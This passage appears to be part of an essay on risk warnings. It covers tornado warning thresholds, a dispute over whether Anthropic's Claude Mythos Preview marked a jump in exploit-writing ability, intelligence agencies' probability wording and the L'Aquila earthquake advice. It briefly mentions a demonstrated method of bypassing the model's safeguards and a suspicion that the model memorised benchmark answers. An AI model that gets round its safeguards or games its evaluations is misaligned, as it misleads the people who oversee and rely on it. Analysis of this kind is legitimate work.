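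Giving people a probability may do more good than reducing false alarms. In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), volunteers decided repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. They received a temperature forecast and a recommendation, and some groups got more false alarms than others. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice, but adding the probability of freezing improved both compliance and the quality of their decisions. Salting roads is a routine choice that people can make calmly, but a family with ten minutes to find shelter may use a probability less well.

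Forecasters already have tools that produce probabilities, such as TORP, a machine-learning program that estimates the chance of a tornado from radar data. The study of 2018 warnings recommends a TORP threshold of 30% to 40%. That range is based on measures such as the hit rate and false alarm ratio, so it doesn't reflect how much harm a missed tornado or a false alarm causes. Someone in a mobile home, which offers little protection, could reasonably want a warning at 10%.

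The Warn-on-Forecast System uses computer models to predict which storms will become dangerous before radar shows a tornado forming. *2025 in a Flash* (2026), from NSSL, the government laboratory that developed the system, reports lead times of up to two hours. The laboratory handed the system to the weather service for demonstration in 2025 and expected much more frequent use during 2026. Research that Brooks and Correia cite found little or no further reduction in deaths once lead time exceeded 15 minutes, though longer notice could still help a hospital that has to move patients.

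In 2025, when tornado warnings were still yes-or-no alarms, NOAA also told Bewley and colleagues that it was working to build probabilities into the software forecasters use to write warnings.

### Why the weather service can tune its threshold

The United States has about 1,200 to 1,400 tornadoes a year. Forecasters find out quickly whether a warning was right, and all the offices use the same definition of a false alarm. They can therefore see the effect of a new warning threshold within a year or two. If 1,200 independent tornadoes occur each year, chance typically changes the hit rate by about two percentage points from one year to the next. Tornadoes come in outbreaks, which makes the real variation larger, but not nearly enough to hide a drop from 70% to 50%.

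With ten events a year, chance alone would typically produce a change of about 22 points. To detect the same drop, an AI developer with that many incidents would need roughly five years of records before changing its threshold and another five after, and its systems would have changed completely in that time.

Even the weather service can't tune its warnings directly to minimize deaths. NOAA told the evaluators that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes, or about 20 a year at most, kill anyone, and that the number of deaths depends heavily on where tornadoes strike and how strong they are. It therefore resisted a recommendation to judge its warnings by deaths and economic losses, though it agreed to test a measure based on deaths. For now, its official targets cover only hits, false alarms and lead time.

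## Claude Mythos Preview and the dispute over whether it was a jump

In April 2026, Anthropic warned that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a leap in hacking ability. Eight months later, people still disagree about how big the leap was and whether events since then support the warning.

### What Anthropic claimed

Breaking into software takes a vulnerability (a flaw in the code) and an exploit (a working way to use the flaw). Anthropic said Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Finding it and several dozen others took a thousand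 runs and cost less than $20,000.

Their most striking comparison used flaws that the web browser Firefox had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in 250. But Anthropic's system card, the technical report it published with the model, says that almost every successful run used the same two flaws. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which limits what an attacker can do after getting in. The result shows a big gain in reliability, but the number of different flaws the models could exploit rose only from one with Opus 4.6 to four with Mythos Preview.

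The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model in April. It found Mythos Preview better than earlier models but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

Outsiders could check few of the findings at first, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes of some of the unpublished findings. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and nobody can later produce a different document that matches it. The hashes prove that Anthropic had these findings in April, but not that the flaws were serious.

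Anthropic did not release the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme through which Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long and wanted defenders to fix their software first. It worried mainly about exploits, and Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to combine its exploits into complete attacks concerned them most.

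Zvi's *Claude Mythos* compares Anthropic's decision with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in February 2019. GPT-2 wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and OpenAI at first released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People now often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. Zvi considers OpenAI's caution reasonable given how little anyone knew, and thinks Anthropic had a much more specific reason to be cautious.

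### Less than one month ahead, or seven

Two analyses of public data measured how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in hacking ability. In May, *How good is Mythos?*, from the newsletter Point Estimate, found almost no lead. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a large one:

| | Point Estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's lead | 0.75 months (90th percentile: 2.6) | 7 months (90% interval: 3 to 13) |
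| Lead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 1.4 months (90th percentile: 4.8) | 3 months (90% interval: 1 to 5) |
| Reference trend | a separate curve for each test | one line since early 2025, for a combined score |
| How it combined the tests | took the median lead | built a single index from about 15 tests |

Part of the difference comes from testing different versions of the model. Some outside testers, including Microsoft, had used a version from partway through development. Epoch AI found this version very close to GPT-5.5, while the one Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Point Estimate wrote that no model had completed AISI's harder simulated attack, Cooling Tower. AISI later reported that the April version completed it in three of ten attempts, and that every other model failed all ten.

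Some of the older tests were also too easy. Point Estimate's best evidence against a jump was CyberGym, in which a model must crash real software using a described flaw. Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, almost exactly on trend, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. But Epoch AI suspects these scores are close to the highest possible, because the instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts. Anthropic later dropped CyberGym because the best models had reached its ceiling.

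A benchmark's ceiling can hide a large difference between models. If unclear tasks limited CyberGym scores to 85%, Mythos Preview would have solved 98% of the solvable tasks and GPT-5.5 96%, so GPT-5.5 would have failed nearly twice as many. Point Estimate fitted its trends to the log-odds of success, which is the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. On that scale, accounting for an 85% ceiling makes the gap between the two models six times as large.

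Epoch AI could also use two newer and harder tests of exploit writing, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from these two tests, along with AISI's simulated networks and a set of tasks on digital contracts. A median, which Point Estimate used, would give these few tests little influence if the model were on trend in most of the others. An index can give them more influence because it uses the size of each gap and the difficulty of each test.

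All-or-nothing scoring could still exaggerate the jump, as Schaeffer and colleagues found with arithmetic. ExploitBench counts both complete exploits and milestones on the way to one. Anthropic's results for some later models show how different the two can look:

| Model | Share of milestones reached | Complete exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 99 |
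| Claude Mythos 5 | 78% | 132 |

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of milestones reached less than doubled, while the number of complete exploits rose 50-fold. Epoch AI used the milestones for its index, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench. Such scoring may explain some of the excitement about AISI's easier simulated attack, which has 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, but Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 in its best attempt.

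Epoch AI's estimate is the better guide to exploit writing because it uses the April version and tests that still had room to measure improvement. Even the bottom of its interval is three months ahead of the trend, which is good evidence of a capability jump. The size of the lead is much less certain, and a few of the most important scores came from Anthropic. The lead also depends on which release date is used. Both analyses date Mythos Preview from its announcement, whereas Point Estimate dated the other models from their public release. About two months after the announcement, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded relative of the model. Using that date would cut Epoch AI's estimated lead to about five months and put the model slightly behind the trend in Point Estimate's analysis.

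Attackers also care about price. Point Estimate calculated that GPT-5.5 cost four to five times less than Mythos Preview for the same amount of text, so an attacker with a fixed budget might have done better with GPT-5.5.

### Anthropic's own index

Anthropic tracks general ability with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes many internal tests. Before Mythos Preview, its best models had gained about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, scored only 1.0 point above the trend, which is less than a month ahead and within the error bars.

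Anthropic also measured how much steeper the trend had become and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it placed the bend. For the highest ratio, the slope after the bend depended on a single model, and therefore heavily on that model's announcement date. If Anthropic had announced the model a month later, the ratio would have been about 2.9.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, worked out what would follow if progress continued at the faster rate, but considered it more likely that Mythos Preview was an outlier. Later scores support the outlier explanation. The post estimated Mythos Preview's score from Anthropic's chart at about 161. Mythos 5, released in June, scored 161.3, and Opus 5 later scored 162.1. At the faster rates Anthropic had measured, scores would have risen by 5 to 12 points between April and June alone. A modest acceleration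 remains possible, because Anthropic recalculates all the scores as it adds models and the error bars are about four points either way.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that the result could be a fluke, or that Anthropic had been behind its competitors and caught up. Anthropic may instead have used an unusually large amount of computation to train the model. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous models, which suggests it was much larger. Either catching up or using unusually large amounts of computation would explain why Opus 4.7 was back on the old trend. Todd also used Anthropic's index to predict that METR would measure an 80% time horizon of about six hours, roughly twice what METR later found.

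The lead also shrinks if the comparison includes other developers. Point Estimate put Mythos Preview one to two months ahead of the industry-wide trend in general ability, and the margin of error for the lower figure included zero. The model's biggest lead on any test was ten months, on SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 93.9%. But OpenAI had found that at least 16.4% of the problems were faulty, so a model could fairly score at most about 84%. Point Estimate suspects that Mythos Preview had memorised some of the answers, although Anthropic denies that memorisation was the main reason for the model's improvement.

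Mythos Preview was therefore probably a jump in exploit writing. The evidence for a jump in general ability is much weaker.

### More flaws found, and more money spent looking

Test scores don't measure the model's effect on real software. Epoch AI found that the number of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities publicly recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 such flaws by early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

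But the partners also had up to $100 million in credits to spend on the search. If an organisation searches four times as much code with the same tool, it may find several times as many flaws. Epoch AI therefore could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from a bigger search. It cites a startup, AISLE, which says even small public models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, which weakens this evidence.

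The curl library, widely used for transferring data, is a harder test because its developers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. This suggests older tools could already find most of what Mythos Preview could, at least in curl, although even an excellent tool would have found little if the code had few flaws left.

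A test that separates ability from spending would give an old model and a new one the same code and the same budget. Carlini and colleagues came close by running Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview once each at about 7,000 places in open-source software. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic ran this test itself, and a run of Mythos Preview may cost more. Still, the result suggests that Mythos Preview was better at both finding and exploiting flaws, with a much smaller gain in finding them.

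### Whether events bore out the warning

Anthropic's prediction that other models would soon have similar skills was partly right. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several of the older tests. Opus 5 later almost equalled Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but it wrote fewer complete exploits. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did not cause a cyber catastrophe. But if Epoch AI is right, GPT-5.5 was about four months behind the April version in the skill that worried Anthropic most. Safeguards may also have limited misuse.

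On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the government feared that hostile actors could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass method it had seen demonstrated had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to cooperate more closely.

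It is hard to say whether this was a false alarm, because the government's letter gave no details of its concern and Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger. The restriction does not prove Anthropic's April warning right either, because a second warning does not show that an attack has happened.

AI-assisted attacks rose that autumn, which fits Anthropic's broad warning that AI could make attacks more frequent. The rise is much weaker evidence for its specific worry about new exploits. Investigators would have to show that attackers had used AI to exploit previously unknown flaws, not just old ones more often. Attackers also had other models available, so similar attacks might well have happened even if Anthropic had never built Mythos Preview.

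### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Anthropic's partners spent months fixing flaws that attackers might otherwise have used. If that work prevented attacks, the warning succeeded, but the outcome would look the same as if the warning had been a false alarm.

Suppose the danger was real, with a 30% chance of a severe wave of new exploits within a year, and early repairs cut that chance to 6%. The probability of a quiet year is then 94%. If the danger was exaggerated and the true chance was only 2%, the probability is 98%. A quiet year therefore favours "exaggerated" over "real" by only 98 to 94, or 1.04 to 1, and it would take about 72 quiet years in a row to reach odds of 20 to 1. Without the repairs, one quiet year would give odds of 1.4 to 1, and nine in a row would reach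 20 to 1.

GPT-2 is easier to judge because OpenAI eventually released the full model, which anyone could then misuse, and no serious wave of misuse followed. The nine-month delay may still have been sensible under the cost-loss rule if its downsides were small compared with the harm OpenAI feared. People who assume a warning was false whenever no harm follows may also take the next one less seriously, though the evidence from tornado warnings is mixed.

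Investigators could learn more from the individual flaws than from the total number of attacks. If old server logs showed that attackers had found some of the same flaws before the patches came out, the patches very probably prevented real break-ins. If attackers never found any of the flaws independently, the danger was probably smaller. Attacks on computers that had not yet installed the patches are harder to interpret, because publishing a patch shows attackers where the flaw was.

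Researchers could also compare serious breaches at organisations that got the model at different times. About 50 had it in April, and Anthropic invited some 150 more in June. But Anthropic chose them partly for their importance, so the groups may have faced different risks. Such breaches are also too rare for groups this small to show a clear effect. If 4% of organisations normally suffered one in six months, 50 organisations would have about two. Halving the risk would reduce this to one, and a difference of one breach could easily be due to chance. Counting attempted attacks that used newly repaired flaws would provide more data. Choosing at random which of several similar organisations gets access first would make the comparison fair.

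A warning is also easier to check if it includes a forecast of what would happen without protection. Anthropic wrote that the consequences of these skills spreading "could be severe", but gave no probability, deadline or measure of severity. It could have estimated, for example, the chance that attackers with unrestricted access to an equally capable model would cause $1 billion of damage through previously unknown flaws within six months. Forecasters could score that estimate once attackers had such access, although the repairs might have made the same attacks harder by then.

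## Words and numbers for probability in intelligence estimates

Readers of Anthropic's warning had to guess how likely severe harm was. Such guesses can differ widely, as US intelligence agencies discovered in 1951. In an estimate finished that March, they concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility".

A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which had worked on the text, and said he had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

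The board had agreed on the phrase "a serious possibility" without agreeing on how likely the attack was. The phrase can't be scored, but written probabilities could have been. Because no attack came, the member who meant 20% would have had a Brier score of 0.04, and the one who meant 80% would have had a score of 0.64.

Ten years later, vague wording played a part in the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), Kennedy thought this meant the odds were good.

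### Kent's scale and the current ones

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to tie a few phrases to numbers. Their first version had 11 phrases, but they decided that intelligence was too inexact for such fine distinctions and cut the list to five. American and British analysts now have official scales of seven:

| Kent, 1964 | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to just under 100% |
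| Probable: 63–87% | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to 5% |

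Kent gave each phrase a midpoint and a margin, such as 75% give or take about 12 percentage points. The table shows these as ranges. The American scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to all US intelligence agencies. The British scale comes from *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), by the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA).

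Kent's first rule was never to put an adjective in front of "possible", because he wanted to keep the word for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. "Serious possibility" broke this rule. The British "realistic possibility" also breaks it, although that term has a probability range attached.

The two official scales don't match. A 40% chance is "unlikely" in an American report but a "realistic possibility" in a British one. The British scale also has gaps, so strictly it has no term for a chance of 8% or exactly 50%.

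Both scales are crude for rare events. The LEAP experts gave two figures for an AI catastrophe by 2030, 0.08% and 1%. Both would count as a "remote chance" on the British scale, although one is 12 times the other. The American scale goes no lower than 1%. Words for low probabilities can also make a danger sound negligible. Kent pointed out that "it is unlikely that Castro will attempt to shoot down a U-2" meant about a 25% chance that he would.

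Many of Kent's colleagues resisted the scale. He called them "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets thought that writers on human affairs could convey only a general sense of how likely something was, and one of them accused Kent of giving language a bogus precision. They argued that many readers were poets too, and would miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer had chosen the word. Kent admitted they were right about the readers and gave up on printing the scale in every estimate.

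### How people read the words

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested how readers interpret sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has its own scale of seven terms for probability. The 223 volunteers, from the University of Illinois community, each read 13 sentences, such as one saying that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent, and estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. One group saw only the words. A second could click a button at any time to see the IPCC's key to the terms. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each term.

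| Term | IPCC definition | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the sentence, people interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than their official definitions, and the median reading was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. The key helped only a little. When Budescu and colleagues asked for the lowest and highest probabilities each term could have been intended to mean, people with the key gave a range that fully fitted the definition 14% of the time, against 6% without it. Printing the numbers in the sentence helped more, reducing the share of best estimates outside the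 official range from 53% to 41%.

Half of the sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative, which may have confused some readers. But answers did not differ systematically between sentences that used the same term.

Budescu and others later repeated the test with over 11,000 people in 24 countries. Most read "very likely" as around 70%, according to Fordham University, Budescu's employer. Adding numbers doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms. But Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that only 40% of people who saw the numbers gave answers that matched the definitions. Budescu told them that some readers' own views of how likely the events were may have influenced their answers.

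Readers respond to the width of a range. In the 2009 experiment, people who saw a narrow range beside "very likely" gave their own ranges, typically 11 points wide, compared with 23 points for people who saw the wide official range. Budescu (2016) therefore advised the IPCC to let its authors narrow the standard range when they have good enough data, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)".

### What rounding costs

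Exact numbers are worth printing only if forecasters can tell a 60% chance from a 70% one. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts of world events, which 1,832 people had made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. They moved each forecast to the middle of the band it fell in, as if the forecaster had used a word and the reader had decoded it perfectly. They then calculated how much worse the Brier scores became:

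| Bands | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, as on the current US scale | 0.7% | 6% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three, like low, moderate and high confidence | 12% | 236% |
| Two, like "we judge" and its opposite | 31% | 562% |

The exact numbers carried information, but most people would have lost very little accuracy by using the current US scale. The superforecasters' enormous losses are less serious than they look, because their scores were so good that a small added error makes a large percentage difference. If a superforecaster gives a 1% chance to an event that doesn't happen, using seven equal bands changes the forecast to about 7% and raises the squared error from 0.0001 to 0.005, which is 50 times as large but still tiny. The superforecasters' median loss was only 1.7% on the current US scale and 10% with seven equal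 bands.

Among forecasts below about 14%, rounding to seven equal bands made superforecasters' logarithmic scores much worse but slightly improved the scores of forecasters as a whole, probably because many people had given tiny probabilities too readily. A difference between 1% and 3% therefore means little unless it comes from someone with a record of getting small probabilities right. The study can't show whether precision helps with forecasts years ahead, because people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed.

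Using words instead of numbers probably loses more information in practice than these figures suggest. Friedman and colleagues assumed that readers know the official probability range for each term, but Budescu's volunteers often misread the terms even when the key was available.

### The record of Canadian analysts

Working intelligence analysts can also give accurate numerical probabilities. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa by 15 Canadian government analysts. The analysts had put probabilities in internal versions of their reports between 2005 and 2011, but left them out of the finished ones. They were on the right side of 50% in 94% of the forecasts. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, which is 69% lower than the 0.240 they would have scored by always giving the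 base rate.

The analysts' probabilities were typically about 13 percentage points from how often the events happened, mainly because they weren't extreme enough. Mandel and Barnes cut this gap to under 5 points by moving the forecasts towards 0% or 100%, so that 75% became 90% and 90% became 100%. In this backtest, they chose the changes using the same forecasts they tested them on. Their correction would also be dangerous for rare events, because it turns every 10% into zero.

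Outcomes were split roughly 60 to 40, so the Canadian record shows little about rare events. Mandel and Barnes also had to exclude a fifth of the forecasts with numerical probabilities because it was unclear whether the event had happened. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) worried in *Judging political judgment* that comparisons with earlier, less successful groups of experts were not like for like. Mandel and Irwin (2021) note in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most agencies don't track their accuracy, so few others could check their records this way.

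### Probability and confidence

Decision-makers also need to know how good the evidence behind a probability is. Someone could be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have little confidence in a 50% estimate for a boxing match between two strangers, because seeing the boxers could change it. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their information, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the situation is.

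Probability and confidence are not fully independent. An analyst who calls an invasion almost certain can't sensibly add that the evidence is poor, as a 2019 paper from the US National Intelligence University points out. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for probability and letters for confidence in the sources, but soon dropped the experiment.

The best-known example of confusing probability with confidence is *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the National Intelligence Estimate that US agencies wrote before the invasion of Iraq. The agencies stated as fact that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and listed this under "high confidence", although they admitted in the same document that they had "little specific information" about the chemical stockpile. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of either kind.

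"High confidence" could have meant that the weapons almost certainly existed, or that the agencies had strong evidence. The moderate-confidence entry on nuclear weapons (quoted in the Senate's later review, in the chapter *D. Explaining Uncertainties*) was even harder to interpret because it combined a claim that Iraq had no nuclear weapon yet with a claim that it was "likely" to have one by 2007 to 2009. Readers could not tell whether "moderate" referred to the evidence for one claim or both, or whether it lowered the probability meant by "likely". One of the low-confidence entries, "when Saddam would use weapons of mass destruction", was a question, so it could not be true or false.

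ODNI now bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, but this hasn't ended the confusion between the two. In January 2017, US agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. Friedman and colleagues note that it defined 14 terms for probability and used none of them in its key judgements. Instead, the CIA and FBI expressed "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency expressed "moderate confidence". Readers could easily have taken these for two different probabilities.

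### The case against numbers

PHIA prefers words because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure like 55% could look too precise. Giving a range avoids much of this problem, since "55% to 75%" is no more precise than the British "likely" and is harder to misread. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found that national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information. But the study also suggests that numbers may have a real drawback, because people who estimated the probabilities themselves were more overconfident when they used numbers, especially if their estimates were less accurate.

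Analysts also fear blame. If they give an attack a 10% chance and the attack happens, critics will say they were wrong, but they can defend "a serious possibility" whatever happens. Kent thought writers chose such phrases partly to escape responsibility. An agency could protect its analysts better by publishing their whole record.

Deep uncertainty, where nobody knows enough to justify any particular number, is a harder problem. Kent wanted analysts to write only "possible" in such cases, but complained that officials would insist on figures for their planning and threaten to get them from someone who knew less. When officials forced his office to produce tables about a future stockpile of nuclear material, it printed a warning across them in red in case someone separated them from the text. A forecaster could instead give a very wide range, or describe the evidence for and against separately,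 as Lohn proposes for AI catastrophe.

Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce trust only slightly. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Stating the uncertainty around a figure lowered trust a little, mostly when it was stated in words instead of as a numerical range. The figures described the present, on subjects such as migration, so the results may not apply to warnings of future disasters.

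Admitting that the evidence is weak reduces trust. In 2021 Claudia Schneider and colleagues showed about 2,100 Americans information on whether eye protection reduces the spread of Covid-19. People who read that the evidence was low quality trusted the information less than people who read nothing about its quality. Reading that the evidence was high quality made no clear difference. People therefore seem to assume that evidence is good unless told otherwise, and they should trust it less when it is weak.

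### Rewriting a vague warning

Suppose an AI developer's risk report contains this warning: "There is a serious possibility that attackers could use the new model to cause significant harm." Readers would have to guess the probability, the period, the size of the harm and the strength of the evidence. With invented figures, a better version might be:

> There is about an 8% chance (range 3% to 13%) that attackers using this model will cause at least $40 million of damage in a single incident between 1 January and 31 December 2027. Our evidence is weak, consisting of two internal tests and the judgement of four staff. An independent test could move the estimate to either end of the range.

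Anyone can score this forecast once the year is over if the developer also names someone to decide whether attackers used the model. An American analyst could add "very unlikely" for readers who prefer words. Readers given only those words would not see that the risk may be high enough to act on.

The developer in the earlier example could pay $2 million for extra checks that would prevent a $40 million loss. At 8%, the expected loss without the checks is $3.2 million, so the developer should pay for them. The width of the range doesn't affect that decision. If the true chance is equally likely to be 3% or 13%, the average is still 8%.

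The range does help the developer decide whether to pay for the independent test first. Suppose the test would reveal which figure is right. The developer would skip the checks at 3%, accepting an expected loss of $1.2 million, and pay $2 million for them at 13%. The average cost would be $1.6 million, compared with $2 million without the test, so the test is worth up to $400,000. If the range were 7% to 9%, the developer would pay for the checks whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing for this decision.

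## The L'Aquila earthquake and the advice given before it

Reassurances can mislead people as badly as vague warnings. On 31 March 2009, an official told residents of L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, that the small earthquakes they had felt for months posed no danger. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people in and around the city. A court later convicted the official and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter over the advice they had given.

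### The radon alarms and the interview

Small earthquakes became more frequent around L'Aquila in January 2009, and schools evacuated several times. In February, Gioacchino Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, began predicting larger ones. He based his predictions on measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground, which he took with home-made detectors. The media reported the predictions widely, and some people left their towns.

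At least two of Giuliani's predictions, on 17 February and 30 March, were false alarms. In *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, Jordan, Chen and colleagues (2011) found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of the L'Aquila earthquake. They also found no convincing evidence for radon or any other proposed precursor. Nobody knew the false alarm rate for many of these precursors.

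Government scientists replied that no prediction method had been validated, that such swarms of small earthquakes were common in the area, and that a much larger earthquake remained unlikely. All of this was true, but people were still frightened. On 30 March a magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck, the strongest so far. Guido Bertolaso, head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, sent its scientific advisers, the Major Risks Commission, to meet in L'Aquila the next day.

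In a wiretapped phone call before the meeting, Bertolaso told a local official that "we want to reassure the public" and called the meeting "more of a media operation". *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013) reports that he also said the experts would say a hundred magnitude 4 tremors were better than silence, because they release energy and prevent a damaging earthquake.

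This theory is wrong. An increase of one magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so a magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases about 2,800 times as much as a magnitude 4. A hundred magnitude 4 tremors would release less than 4% of that energy, and L'Aquila had had only one. Small earthquakes can also trigger others, which makes further earthquakes more likely.

Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, repeated the theory in a television interview before the experts met. He said the scientific community had told him there was "no danger" because the fault was discharging energy. When a journalist prompted him, he encouraged people to stop worrying and have a glass of wine, according to Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake*.

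At their short meeting, the experts concluded that a series of small earthquakes could not be considered "a sure predictor of a strong event". Jordan calls this correct but incomplete. The statement would also have been correct if the small earthquakes had raised the chance of a large one to 50%.

Shortly before 11 pm on 5 April, a magnitude 3.9 earthquake shook the city. People in the region often spend the night outdoors after a strong tremor, and Vincenzo Vittorini, a local surgeon, discussed doing so with his wife and nine-year-old daughter. He remembered official statements that each tremor reduced the danger, and persuaded them to stay inside. The large earthquake struck at 3:32 am, and their apartment building collapsed, killing his wife, his daughter and five other people.

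### From "this alarm has no basis" to "you are safe"

Giuliani's predictions led officials to address whether a large earthquake was coming, yes or no. People wanted to know this, but no scientist could tell them. The officials could have said that the radon alarms were worthless but that the swarm had made a large earthquake more likely than usual. Jordan thinks the predictions distracted them from explaining the increased risk and from advising people how to prepare.

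Dismissing a worthless alarm doesn't make an earthquake any less likely, and in L'Aquila the swarm had already raised the probability well above normal.

People took the officials' reassurances as what seismologists call an anti-alarm, a definite statement that no large earthquake will occur. Officials who issue anti-alarms are rarely proved wrong, just as "no tornado" was right 98.2% of the time in Finley's day. Etienne and Palermo (2012), in *The L’Aquila earthquake case is not “science on trial”*, argue that officials in countries such as Italy have sometimes played down risks to reassure the public, with few consequences for themselves.

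### How likely the earthquake was

Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016), in *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*, later reconstructed the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 or more near L'Aquila. The table gives the chance for a single day, just before the earthquake:

| Basis of the estimate | Chance within a day | Compared with normal |
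|---|---|---|
| Long-term average | 0.0002% | 1 |
| Two standard models of how earthquakes cluster | 0.005% and 0.01% | about 20 and 45 times |
| Number of recent small earthquakes | 0.01% | about 45 times |
| Number and sizes of recent small earthquakes | 0.45% | about 2,000 times |

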